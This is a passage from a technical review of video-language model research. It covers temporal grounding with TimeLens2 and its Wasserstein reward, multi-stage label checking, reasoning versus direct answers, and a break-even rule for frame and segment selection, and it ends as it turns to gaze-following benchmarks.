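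The benchmark slightly favours the combined method. Before release, Seo and Kim reviewed the 164 queries for which CLIP's ten best guesses missed the event, and removed 102 of them as faulty. Even if the combined method had scored zero on all 102, its mIoU would still have been 33.9.

The search is also harder when evidence recurs, because the model has to find every occurrence. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the correct answer consists of five separate appearances of a pair of handcuffs, so a model that stops at the first misses the other four.

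Training can improve the search itself. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on the same data with different limits on training sequence length, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Raising the limit barely changed the score on Charades (56.1 to 56.3), but it raised the scores on VUE-TR-V2 from 41.6 to 45.6 and on Ego4D-NLQ from 14.5 to 17.8. Training on clips trimmed around the answer would remove the distractors that the model has to learn to reject.

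### Labels made in one pass

Long videos are hard to label for training. An annotator, human or machine, who watches an hour of footage once may mark the wrong occurrence, miss a repeat or get the boundaries wrong. Noisy labels greatly reduce performance even on short videos. In *TimeLens*, replacing them with cleaner ones added 11.8 to 12.7 points on each of the three corrected sets.

Zhu and colleagues split the labelling into smaller decisions:

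1. A model describes the whole video and then each 20- to 60-second clip.
2. A second model uses the descriptions to write a query and list the clips that seem to match it.
3. Two other models look at those clips independently and mark when the event happens, or report that it doesn't.
4. Software keeps the query only if the two answers have a temporal IoU above 0.9.
5. An additional model checks that the footage matches the meaning of the query.
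6. A larger model looks at three seconds on either side of each boundary and adjusts it.

The result is TimeLens2-93K, with 93,232 queries on 23,793 videos. About 13% of the queries have more than one correct interval. To see what the checks were worth, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the labels from each stage:

| Labels used for training | Queries | Mean mIoU over seven benchmarks |
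|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 34.7 |
| One model's labels, unchecked | 735,400 | 42.0 |
| After the agreement check | 174,200 | 43.4 |
| After the check on meaning | 93,200 | 44.1 |
| After adjusting the boundaries | 93,200 | 45.8 |

The checks add 3.8 points while discarding seven-eighths of the data. Even the unchecked labels add 7.3 points, but the model that made them had already looked at short candidate clips, so the table doesn't measure the harm of labelling a long video in one pass.

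The closest available comparison is with TimeLens-100K, an older dataset for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the queries and times in a single request per video. Training on it gave an average of 39.4, and only 33.8 on VUE-TR-V2, compared with 46.0 for the new data. But most TimeLens-100K videos are under four minutes long, so the gap reflects video length as well as labelling.

Training on only the first 5% of the new data, about 4,700 queries, raised the average score from 34.7 to 42.8. Every query in the data is a description, yet training on the full set also raised the score on MomentSeeker's questions from 15.3 to 25.8. These gains suggest that the model had been limited more by too little training in searching than by an inability to recognise events.

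The agreement check keeps only events that two existing models place almost identically, so it probably discards many of the hard cases from which a stronger model could learn, a loss that the scores don't reflect.

### A near miss and a distant error

After learning from labels, TimeLens2 goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each query, software scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The usual score is temporal IoU. If all eight answers miss the event, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing about where to look.

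Take an event from 100 to 110 seconds, a near miss of 112 to 122 and a distant error of 900 to 910. Both answers have a temporal IoU of 0. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues add a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. They spread one unit of weight evenly over the predicted intervals and another over the true ones. The distance is

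W = ∫ |F_pred(t) − F_true(t)| dt,

where F(t) is the share of the weight that lies before time t. The reward is

R = exp(−W / L),

where L is the total length of the true intervals. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to L.) For two intervals of equal length, W is simply the distance between their starting points. The near miss has W = 12, so R = exp(−1.2), or about 0.30. The distant error has W = 800, so R = exp(−80), which is practically zero.

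| Answer | Temporal IoU | W in seconds | Wasserstein reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 104 to 116 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 112 to 122 | 0 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 140 to 150 | 0 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 900 to 910 | 0 | 800 | almost 0 |
| 0 to 3,600 | 0.003 | 1,698 | almost 0 |

The last row shows that a model can't earn the reward by returning the whole video, because the reward formula divides by the length of the true event, not the predicted one.

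The same formula handles repeated events. In the earlier example of an event that happens twice, temporal IoU was higher for the answer with only the first occurrence (0.5) than for the one with both occurrences four seconds late (0.43). The Wasserstein reward is 0.007 for the answer with one occurrence and 0.82 for the answer with both. Training adds the two scores, so the answer with both occurrences gets 1.25 and the other gets 0.51.

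In groups where every answer had missed the event, the new reward distinguished between answers 75.8% of the time. But the reward falls quickly as answers get further from the event. For a nine-second event, an answer that is 30 seconds late gets a reward of 0.04 and one that is a minute late gets 0.001, so two answers in the wrong part of an hour-long video still get almost the same reward.

The results follow this pattern. Zhu and colleagues took 4,332 answers from the model trained on temporal IoU alone, none of which overlapped the event, and checked the answers of the model trained with both scores:

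| Gap between the answer and the event | Answers | Share that overlapped the event after adding the Wasserstein reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one event length | 644 | 21.9% |
| One to five event lengths | 808 | 15.8% |
| More than five event lengths | 2,880 | 5.7% |

The average mIoU rose from 47.0 to 47.7. Three variants that spread the weight differently, for example around the centre of each interval, reached 47.4 to 47.6. Giving some credit for close answers therefore matters more than the exact formula.

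### How much the corrections add up to

| Model size | Short sets, before and after | Long and first-person sets, before and after | All seven, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 45.2 → 58.6 | 19.3 → 34.0 | 30.4 → 44.5 | 14.2 |
| 4B | 54.1 → 62.0 | 20.2 → 37.0 | 34.7 → 47.7 | 13.0 |
| 8B | 51.5 → 62.5 | 13.7 → 37.2 | 29.9 → 48.0 | 18.1 |

The base models are Qwen3-VL at the same sizes, and the scores are mIoU. The 8B model gains more because it starts lower, scoring below the 2B and 4B models on long videos before training. After training, the 4B and 8B models score nearly the same.

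TimeLens2-4B also beats Qwen3.5-397B, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters, on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 7.5 points. This shows that general training teaches a model little about finding moments. TimeLens2-4B leads VideoChat3-4B, the strongest competitor of its size, by 3.9 points.

Training on labelled examples accounts for 11.7 of the 4B model's 13.0-point gain. Reinforcement learning with temporal IoU adds 0.6, and the Wasserstein reward, the paper's most distinctive idea, adds 0.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels and the practice at searching full videos.

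This order of importance may not hold for other starting points. In *TimeLens*, reinforcement learning alone averaged 49.4 on the three short sets, while training on labelled examples with the same computing time averaged 46.4. The score peaked after about 310 steps of reinforcement learning, when the reward stopped rising, and then fell. Selecting examples that the model got wrong also helped. On the newer Qwen3-VL, reinforcement learning did not help until the team first trained the model on labelled examples, probably because Qwen3-VL's developers had already used reinforcement learning for grounding.

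### Whether reasoning text helps

The TimeLens team trained one version of its model to write out its reasoning before answering and one to give the times directly, with these results in mIoU:

| Version | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 42.7 | 41.2 | 57.8 | 1.9× |
| Answers directly | 48.3 | 43.1 | 56.7 | 1× |

Reasoning lowered the Charades score by 5.6 points and nearly doubled training time, though it helped slightly on QVHighlights. The team's explanation is that the queries mostly test perception. For a query like "a person opens a door", the model has little to work out, and the hard part is seeing when the door starts to move. During training, the reasoning shrank to little more than a brief description of the scene. Since the reward depended only on the final times, nothing encouraged the model to write reasoning that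 helped it examine the video.

Two studies suggest that reasoning adds little when a model has to locate events in a video. In *Video-OPD* (2026), adding reasoning lowered the mIoU on the corrected Charades set from 52.0 to 48.7. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) uses a model that answers, reasons, and then answers again, but on grounding benchmarks it stops the model after the first answer because that answer is good enough.

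In other studies, however, reasoning helped. Zhu and colleagues turned it on for all but the smallest Qwen3.5 model because it substantially improved their grounding, though they publish no scores without it. They left it off for the smallest, the 2B model, which often got stuck in endless reasoning loops on long videos. *TempCloze* (2026), a test in which models identify the missing middle of a video, found that reasoning improved timing by 15 points for Seed 1.8 and 14 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. But it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's scores by 26 points on matching the content and 38 points on following how the action progresses.

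The kind of query seems to explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues wrote 1,890 queries that don't describe the target. For example, the answer to "Locate the action that caused the burglar to fall" is an earlier moment when a boy pours water on the stairs. The videos average 108 seconds, so the queries test reasoning more than search. The best of 22 models, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, scored 49.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5 without sound. Two people who each answered a sample of 200 queries averaged 65.3.

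When the researchers told the models what the target looked like, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 44.4 to 63.9, close to the human score. It could find when the event happened once it knew what to look for, although the description also gave it more details to match. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash gained less, rising from 49.6 to 59.1.

But the best way to prompt for that inference depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro did best when it answered the question first and then found when its answer occurs in the video (49.8, against 44.4 when it did both in one pass). Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash did best reasoning in one pass, and Qwen3.8-Flash did best giving the times directly (39.3 against 38.2).

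Two training methods try to make the reasoning useful by rewarding it directly. *TimeThink* (2026) scores the intervals that the model cites at each step as well as the final answer. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) shuffles the frames around the true start and end of the event and rewards the model if its reasoning becomes less probable, which shows that the reasoning depended on what happened at those moments. Both methods address the weakness in the TimeLens experiment, where the model was not scored on what it wrote before its answer. The TimeLens result is therefore good evidence against rewarding only the final times, but weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

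### What an average of 48 leaves unsolved

TimeLens2-8B averages 48.0 across benchmarks, but it scores 70.2 on QVHighlights and 19.0 on Ego4D-NLQ. On first-person video, the smaller 4B model finds an interval with a temporal IoU above 0.3 for 26% of queries. It usually picks the wrong part of the recording. Imprecise boundaries can't explain most of the failures, because an interval for a ten-second event can be off by more than five seconds and still pass that threshold.

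Across the seven benchmarks, the model's answer didn't overlap the event at all in 4,332 of 16,196 queries (27%), and two-thirds of those answers were more than five times the event's length away. The Wasserstein reward rarely corrects errors that large. A separate retrieval step is more promising, given CLIP's results on hour-long videos, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test their models with a retrieval step or on Seo and Kim's benchmark.

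Another gap is sound, since TimeLens2 and most of the models it competes with use only the frames. On Feng and colleagues' queries that depend on sound alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.1 with the soundtrack and 24.9 without it. To find the moment in a meeting when the group agreed on a budget, a model needs to hear the agreement, and better training on silent frames won't make that possible.

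## When asking the model to pick the key segments fails

Direct prompting means asking the model in words to name the key segments, with no extra training or search tool. For example, someone with a two-hour recording of a meeting could ask the model which segments show the budget vote, then send back only those segments at a higher frame rate. Models answer much better from the right clip than from the whole video, but on long recordings they often pick the wrong part.

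Developers have three other ways to choose what the model looks at:

- A separate image-text encoder, such as CLIP or Google's SigLIP, scores how well each frame matches the question, and software passes the best matches to the language model.
- A trained localiser picks frames or intervals for a question. TimeLens2 is one that returns intervals.
- In repeated search, the system looks at part of the video, decides where to look next and continues until it has enough, as Gemini does in its agentic mode.

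Whichever method picks the segments, the model receives little or nothing from the rest of the video. A wrong choice can therefore produce worse results than uniform sampling.

### A model can't name a moment it never received

Asking a model to pick the key segments is circular. If it receives 64 frames from an hour of video, the frames are 56 seconds apart, and a nine-second event has a 16% chance of appearing in one of them. The model can only guess where the event is unless a frame shows it, and in that case the evidence was already in the input, so naming the segment helps only by letting the model look at it again more closely.

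Direct prompting is most useful when the frames miss the moment but show the scene around it. Suppose someone drops a key, a one-second event, during a three-minute kitchen scene. About three of the 64 frames will show the kitchen, and the chance that one shows the drop is 1.8%. If the model names the kitchen scene and the software takes 64 new frames from it, the frames are 2.8 seconds apart and the chance rises to 36%. Taking the 64 frames from a 30-second window around the drop would make it certain that one shows it, but the model would have to pick that window using frames that probably don't show the drop.

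Training a model to choose doesn't remove this limit. *Evidence-Driven Dynamic Visual Selector for Efficient Long Video Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EviSelect, a small trained selector that begins with a quick pass over frames taken at fixed intervals. When that pass used a frame every two seconds, the answering model scored 62.1% on LongVideoBench, compared with 57.4% for uniform sampling. The score fell to 60.9% with a frame every four seconds and to 58.3% with one every eight seconds, by which point about four-fifths of the gain was gone.

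*M-LLM Based Video Frame Selection for Efficient Video Understanding* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a selector that always starts from 128 uniformly spaced frames. It raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 1.1 points on Video-MME's medium-length videos. On the long videos, where the frames are about 19 seconds apart, the gain was 0.3 points, or about three questions out of 900.

### The break-even rule

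Let h be the probability that the chosen segment holds the evidence. The model's accuracy is then

h × (hit accuracy) + (1 − h) × (miss accuracy),

where hit accuracy is its score when the segment holds the evidence and miss accuracy is its score when it doesn't. Choosing beats uniform sampling only when

h > (uniform accuracy − miss accuracy) / (hit accuracy − miss accuracy).

In an invented example, a model answers 60% of questions correctly with uniformly sampled frames, 80% when the chooser picks the right segments, and 35% when it picks the wrong ones. Choosing segments then improves accuracy only if h, the share of questions for which the chooser is right, exceeds 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. A chooser that is right 70% of the time would raise accuracy to 66.5%, and one that is right 40% of the time would lower it to 53%.

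The threshold depends heavily on how well uniform sampling works. If uniform accuracy were 0.70, h would have to exceed 0.78. If it were 0.45, as it might be on a very long video, h would only have to exceed 0.22. A mediocre chooser can therefore raise accuracy on long videos but lower it on short ones.

*KFS-Bench* (Li, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurements needed to calculate real thresholds. Annotators marked every scene that a viewer needs to answer each of 888 Video-MME questions and 1,291 LongVideoBench questions. The researchers then gave models only frames from the marked scenes, or only frames from the rest of the video. The table compares these results with those from 64 uniformly sampled frames and from 64 frames chosen by ASCS, the researchers' selection method, which combines CLIP scores with a preference for varied frames. The uniform and ASCS columns are weighted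 averages of the published results for questions that need one scene and questions that need several.

| Model and questions | No relevant frames | Uniform | ASCS | Only relevant frames | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, Video-MME | 53.8% | 64.3% | 67.7% | 73.2% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Video-MME | 49.7% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 72.5% | 0.59 |
| InternVL3-8B, LongVideoBench | 52.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 0.32 |
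| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LongVideoBench | 51.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 81.6% | 0.29 |

A chooser must be right more than half the time on Video-MME but only about a third of the time on LongVideoBench. ASCS beats uniform sampling in all four rows but closes only 13% to 38% of the gap between uniform frames and human-marked scenes.

These thresholds are approximate. *KFS-Bench* doesn't state how many frames the controlled runs used, so the number may differ from the 64 in the other columns. The irrelevant frames also came from all over the rest of the video, whereas a wrongly chosen segment would show only one part of it. If seeing only one part lowered miss accuracy by five points, the threshold for InternVL3-8B on Video-MME would rise from 0.54 to 0.64.

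The same experiment helps explain why uniform sampling is hard to beat. When a fifth of the frames were relevant, even if they covered as few of the needed scenes as the test allowed, InternVL3-8B's score on Video-MME rose from 53.8% to 64.6%, about what it gets with uniform sampling. A few relevant frames account for much of the possible gain, and uniform sampling often includes them.

Asking for a single key segment can also miss scenes the question depends on. About 31% of the Video-MME questions and 26% of the LongVideoBench questions need more than one scene, with averages of 3.4 and 2.5 scenes. When given only relevant frames that covered as few scenes as possible, InternVL3-8B scored 67.3% on Video-MME, almost six points below its score with full coverage. A prompt should therefore ask for every relevant segment.

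The rule also gives a rough check on the three open models that Liu and colleagues asked for event times on Moment-Video. Qwen3.6-27B scored 30.7% on the 300 annotated questions and 15.7% with the decisive events cut out. Even if it answered perfectly whenever it had the right segments, h would have to exceed 0.18 for it to beat 30.7%. It correctly timed every necessary event for only 9% of the questions. For Gemma-4-31B, the threshold is 0.12 and the model timed every necessary event for 10% of the questions. For InternVL3.5-30B, the figures are 0.09 and 4%. However, a match required a temporal IoU of at least 0.5, and segments padded by a few seconds on each side would contain the evidence more often. The test also didn't include answering the questions, and the models' accuracy figures come from separate runs on the full set of frames.

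Keeping some uniformly sampled frames alongside the chosen segment reduces the accuracy lost when the model chooses the wrong one. In the invented example, if this raised miss accuracy from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered hit accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78, the threshold would fall from 0.56 to 0.36.

### When models name segments or frames

*LVSum* (Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues, 2026) tests direct prompting for summaries instead of questions, with two proprietary models and one open model. The 72 videos average 16 minutes. Each model received 96 evenly spaced frames and a timestamped transcript, and had to list the segments that belong in a summary no longer than 15% of the video. Up to ten people had made their own lists for each video. The score is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and here measures how well the model's ranking of each second's importance agrees with people's.

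| Who chose the segments | Kendall's τ | Share of the video chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 0.134 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.101 | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.089 | about 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.064 | about 56% |
| Random segments | 0.013 | about 18% |
| Evenly spaced segments | 0.003 | about 18% |

(The methods section names the Claude model as Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which model was tested.) The models chose segments far better than chance, and Claude came within about a quarter of the human score. But Claude returned twice as much footage as the prompt allowed, and Qwen returned more than half of each video. Lists that long hardly narrow the search. When the researchers cut every list to 15%, Claude stayed slightly ahead of Gemini, and Qwen was well behind.

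Much of the models' success came from the transcript. Claude scored 0.089 with the transcript alone and 0.062 with the frames alone. Speech covers the whole video, so a transcript can capture moments that the sampled frames miss. With frames alone, Gemini improved from 0.036 to 0.056 as the number of frames rose from 24 to 64, then barely changed up to 128. These results don't show whether the models could find the evidence for a particular question. People agree only weakly about what belongs in a summary, while the evidence for a question is usually much less subjective.

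Hu and colleagues did include an answering step, with models from 2024. They took 128 frames from each video, used several methods to choose among them, and gave LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B the same number of chosen frames each time.

| Method of choosing frames | ActivityNet-QA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| CLIP similarity to the question | 53.7% | 62.2% |
| A model says yes or no to each frame | 54.0% | 63.2% |
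| A model explains, then judges each frame | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| As above, plus a language model that picks from captions of all frames | 55.5% | 63.9% |
| Trained selector | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The captioning step is close to direct prompting, since one model names the useful frames from an overview of the whole video. It gave the best results, but they were only 2.0 and 1.5 points above uniform sampling. NExT-QA's videos last less than a minute, so 128 frames is more than two per second and circularity hardly matters. Uniform sampling also leaves little room for improvement on such short videos. The method is slow because a model has to judge and caption every frame separately, so the researchers trained a small selector to imitate it.

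### Encoders that miss the useful frames

Scoring frames with CLIP or SigLIP takes much less compute, but the scores can be a poor guide. *Do Video Language Models Really Know Where to Look?* (Ok and Lee, 2025) tested SigLIP on EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos about three minutes long. Ok and Lee gave each model 32 frames and varied how those frames were chosen.

| Frames given to the model | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VideoLLaMA3-7B |
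|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| Best match with the question | 55.6% | 44.6% |
| Worst match with the question | 56.2% | 53.0% |
| Best match with the correct answer | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| Best single window, chosen afterwards | 80.0% | 53.4% |

The frames SigLIP rated most relevant were no more useful than those it rated least relevant, and LLaVA-OneVision did worse with either set than with uniformly sampled frames. The wording of the query explains part of this. Encoders like SigLIP learn mostly from captions, which describe what a picture shows, but a question such as "what is he doing?" contains little that can be matched to a picture. Giving SigLIP the text of the correct answer instead raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 13.2 points. This isn't a usable method because the answer isn't known in advance, but it suggests rewriting the question as a description before searching.

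This may also explain why CLIP did so well in Seo and Kim's tests on hour-long videos, where the queries were descriptions. Uniform sampling is also much weaker on hour-long videos than on three-minute ones.

Picking the highest-scoring frames may also contribute to the failure. Neighbouring frames look alike and get similar scores, so the top 32 can come from a few near-identical moments. Hu and colleagues avoid this by skipping the neighbours of each frame they pick. The 80% in the last row is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because picking the best of many windows after the fact also counts lucky guesses as correct.

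### Questions about one moment and about the whole video

Selecting key segments can only help if the evidence is concentrated in part of the video. *DIvide, then Ground* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates localised questions, such as "What kind of bike is the man riding?", from global ones, such as "What title best summarizes this video?" It classes 479 of Video-MME's 2,700 questions as global and every question in LongVideoBench as localised.

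As three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received more uniformly sampled frames, their accuracy rose and then fell. Most of the fall came from localised questions, while scores on global ones stayed fairly stable. The researchers attribute this to the irrelevant frames that crowd the input when the evidence is in one place.

Their method, DIG, treats the two kinds of question differently:

1. A language model labels the question as global or localised. Global questions get uniform sampling.
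2. For a localised question, software takes two frames per second, divides the video where neighbouring frames look different, and keeps the middle frame of each stretch.
3. The video model scores each of these frames from 0 to 100, considering both the frame itself and whether the footage around it may hold evidence.
4. Software keeps the frames that score well above average, adds two stretches of footage on each side, and samples the final frames evenly from the result.

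This is still prompting, but it reduces the circularity because the model sees a frame from every visually distinct part of the video before picking any. The model could still miss a brief event in an unchanging shot, since the middle frame may not show it.

With 32 frames, DIG raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 59.5% to 67.2% on MLVU, another long-video benchmark, and from 56.9% to 60.4% on LongVideoBench. Replacing the model's scores with CLIP's lowered the LongVideoBench result to 56.2%, slightly below uniform sampling. On global questions, selection did about as well as uniform sampling and sometimes worse, despite requiring more computation.

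Keeping no footage around the key segments gave the worst results, and keeping eight stretches on each side did worse than keeping two or four. A prompt that asks for key segments should therefore include some margin around each one.

DIG takes a lot of computation. Uniform sampling levelled off at 62.5% on LongVideoBench, and DIG passed that score only when it used more than 720 trillion operations per question. Because of its scoring and selection steps, DIG needs at least about 680 trillion, so anyone with less compute would have to use uniform sampling.

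### Gains that shrink with more frames

The KFS-Bench study tested four selection methods at two frame budgets. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) balances CLIP similarity against coverage of the video. Inverse Transform Sampling (ITS) draws more frames from the parts with high CLIP scores. K-means ignores the question and picks frames that look different from one another. The table shows each method's gain over uniform sampling, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

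| Method | Video-MME, 32 frames | Video-MME, 64 frames | LongVideoBench, 32 frames | LongVideoBench, 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| AKS | 1.9 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ITS | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| ASCS | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

As the break-even rule predicts, seven of the eight gains shrink when the frame budget doubles, because uniform sampling becomes more accurate. The gains are larger on LongVideoBench, where every question is localised and the break-even threshold is lower.

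In the KFS-Bench study, Li and colleagues chose the ASCS settings that gave the highest accuracy on the test questions, so the figures for ASCS are somewhat optimistic. But its advantage doesn't depend entirely on that tuning. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B on LongVideoBench, all ten settings they report beat uniform sampling, by 3.8 to 5.3 points.

Other studies also found that frame selection helps less as the number of frames grows. The selector from Hu and colleagues raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on LongVideoBench by 7.0 points with 4 frames and by 3.7 points with 32. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B, the gain fell from 4.2 points to 0.3. In the DIG study, Li and colleagues tested up to 256 frames. At 128 frames on LongVideoBench, AKS scored 60.4% and Q-Frame, another method that uses CLIP, scored 59.8%, both below uniform sampling at 61.9%. DIG still led at 256 frames, but its gain on MLVU had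 fallen from 7.7 points to 3.3. A gain measured at 8 or 16 frames is therefore weak evidence of how much selection would help a model that can take several hundred.

Liu and colleagues tested versions of two selectors, AKS and A.I.R., on Moment-Video, and neither consistently beat uniform sampling. A.I.R. returns to promising parts of the video in several rounds. Both selectors used CLIP, and the answering model always received 64 frames in order.

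| Model | Accuracy with uniform sampling | Change with AKS, in points | Change with A.I.R., in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.4% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 10.4% | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.0% | +0.9 | +1.0 |

No difference exceeds one point, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. Half of the videos last eight seconds or less, so 64 uniform frames already give those videos at least eight frames per second. Uniform sampling placed at least one frame inside 582 of the 609 events that the researchers had timed. AKS covered 567 and A.I.R. between 559 and 562, because both concentrated frames in some places and left gaps in others. Frame selection could add little here and risked missing events. The result is evidence about short videos with brief events and doesn't carry over to hour-long recordings.

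### Selectors that do raise accuracy

EviSelect chooses segments using the answering model's attention instead of CLIP. It gives the model the question and one small frame for every two seconds of video, then reads the attention weights, which show how strongly the question draws on each frame. A selector with 0.1 billion parameters uses these weights to decide which two-second segments to keep, how many frames to take from each, and at what resolution. The selector is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for using fewer tokens.

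| Model | Method | Tokens used for the answer | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Uniform | 3,360 | 57.4% | 64.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | EviSelect | 1,701 | 62.1% | 69.1% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Uniform | 2,912 | 55.4% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EviSelect | 1,439 | 59.2% | 66.1% | 60.8% |

These are solid gains on both models. Accuracy also depends on the source of the clues. With LLaVA-Video on LongVideoBench, a selector trained on CLIP scores reached 60.3%, while one trained on random numbers reached 56.4%, below uniform sampling.

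The savings are smaller than they look because the token counts leave out the first pass. At 20 tokens per frame, that pass takes 7,200 tokens for a 12-minute video, about twice as many as the uniform input. Zhang and colleagues report a 3.9-fold speed-up over TSPO, another trained selector, but EviSelect is still slower than uniform sampling, taking 2.55 seconds per question compared with 0.78.

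The comparison with DIG is also uneven. The paper lists DIG at 57.9% on LongVideoBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is DIG's published score with 16 frames. With 32 frames, DIG scored 60.4%, higher than EviSelect's 59.2%, although the two studies used different set-ups.

A trained selector also works less well with other models. With the selector trained with Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-Video scored 59.8% on LongVideoBench, halfway between its scores with uniform sampling and with its own selector. Outsiders can't use the method with proprietary models such as GPT or Gemini because they can't access the models' attention.

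Picking useful frames doesn't require precise timing. The selector from Hu and colleagues had an R1@0.5 of only 43.9% on QVHighlights, yet the frames it picked improved answers on several benchmarks. Training a localiser to find exact intervals is a different problem from training a selector to pick frames that lead to correct answers, and a high temporal grounding score doesn't guarantee better answers.

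Evidence for repeated search is weaker. The A.I.R. result comes from videos too short to need repeated search. Google reports gains of up to 7% for agentic mode, but those gains don't show how often the system loaded the right part of the video. LongVidSearch attributes most of GPT-5's errors to the search, although the clips were given as written captions.

### What a test on frontier models would need

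How well direct prompting works on the strongest models is an open question. None of these studies has a current frontier model pick segments and answer from them alone, then compares its results with those from both uniform sampling and human-marked segments. *LVSum* tests recent proprietary models but has no answering step, and *KFS-Bench* has human-marked scenes but tests small open models.

The 2,179 questions that the KFS-Bench annotators marked would make a good starting point. An evaluator could give the model the same number of frames, N, in each of these conditions:

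- uniform frames from the whole video
- frames from the segments that the model named after receiving N uniform frames
- frames from random segments of the same total length
- frames from the human-marked scenes
- frames from everywhere except those scenes

The random segments show whether the model chooses better than chance. The last two conditions approximate hit and miss accuracy, and comparing the named segments with the marked scenes gives h. If h is above the threshold and accuracy still doesn't improve, the answering step or the thresholds need checking. If h is below it, the model is choosing segments badly.

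Direct prompting uses N frames to choose segments and another N to answer, so the evaluator should also test the simplest alternative, which is to give the model 2N uniformly sampled frames at once.

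## Measuring whether a model can tell where someone is looking

A model can receive the right frames, find the right one and still misread it. Gaze is a good test of this because researchers can use single images, which rules out dropped frames and failed searches as causes of error. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested gaze this way with the EyeVLM benchmark, first released in May 2026.

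EyeVLM has two tasks. For gaze following, the model receives an image and the coordinates of a box around one person's head. It returns the point the person is looking at and the probability that this point lies inside the image. For social gaze, it receives boxes around two heads and returns the probability that a relation holds between the two people. The relation is one person looking at the other's head, mutual gaze, or shared attention.

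The images come from three older datasets: GazeFollow (everyday photographs), VideoAttentionTarget (frames from 50 shows on YouTube) and ChildPlay (frames of children playing, often with adults).

### Distance and angle

Recasens, Khosla and colleagues built the GazeFollow dataset and defined the two usual scores for gaze following (*Where are they looking?*, 2015). Ten people marked where each person in the test set was looking, and the average of their marks is the true point. Distance is the length of the straight line between the predicted point and the true point, with the image scaled to 1 wide and 1 high. Angular error is the angle between the lines from the person's eyes to these two points.

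An answer can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose someone's eyes are at (0.2, 0.3), measured from the top left corner, and the target is at (0.8, 0.3). An answer halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.3), has no angular error but is 0.3 from the target. If the person is instead looking down at a phone at (0.2, 0.4), an answer of (0.3, 0.3) is only 0.14 from the target but 90° off. Neither score measures depth directly, so an answer can be close to the target in the picture but several metres behind it in the room.

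The table gives gaze-following results on GazeFollow. The first four rows are reference points from Recasens and colleagues on the whole test set, and the others are EyeVLM's results on the first 1,000 samples of that set.

| Source of the answer | Distance | Angular error |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.484 | 69° |
| Always the centre of the image | 0.313 | 49° |
| Neural network from 2015 | 0.190 | 24° |
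| One person | 0.096 | 11° |
| MTGS, a specialised gaze model | 0.096 | 11.0° |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.164 | 22.4° |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.175 | 24.3° |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.183 | 25.1° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 29.9° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.107 | 14.2° |

Gemini is clearly better than the 2015 network, GPT-5.4 is about level with it, and the smaller Qwen model is worse. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a language model trained on gaze, reports that the median distance between head and target in GazeFollow images is 0.42. At that distance, an error of 16° puts the answer about 0.12 from the target, or 230 pixels to one side in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, which is often far enough to land on the wrong object.

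MTGS does as well as one person on GazeFollow, which leaves little room to measure further progress in specialised models. VideoAttentionTarget leaves more room, since MTGS's average distance there is 0.097 and one person's is 0.051.

A model can predict the correct point without following the person's gaze. *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following* (2026) shows that Gaze-LLE, another specialised model, often picks a conspicuous object, such as something a person is handling, when the person is looking elsewhere. People usually look at what they are handling, so this shortcut often gives the right answer.

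### What prompting changes

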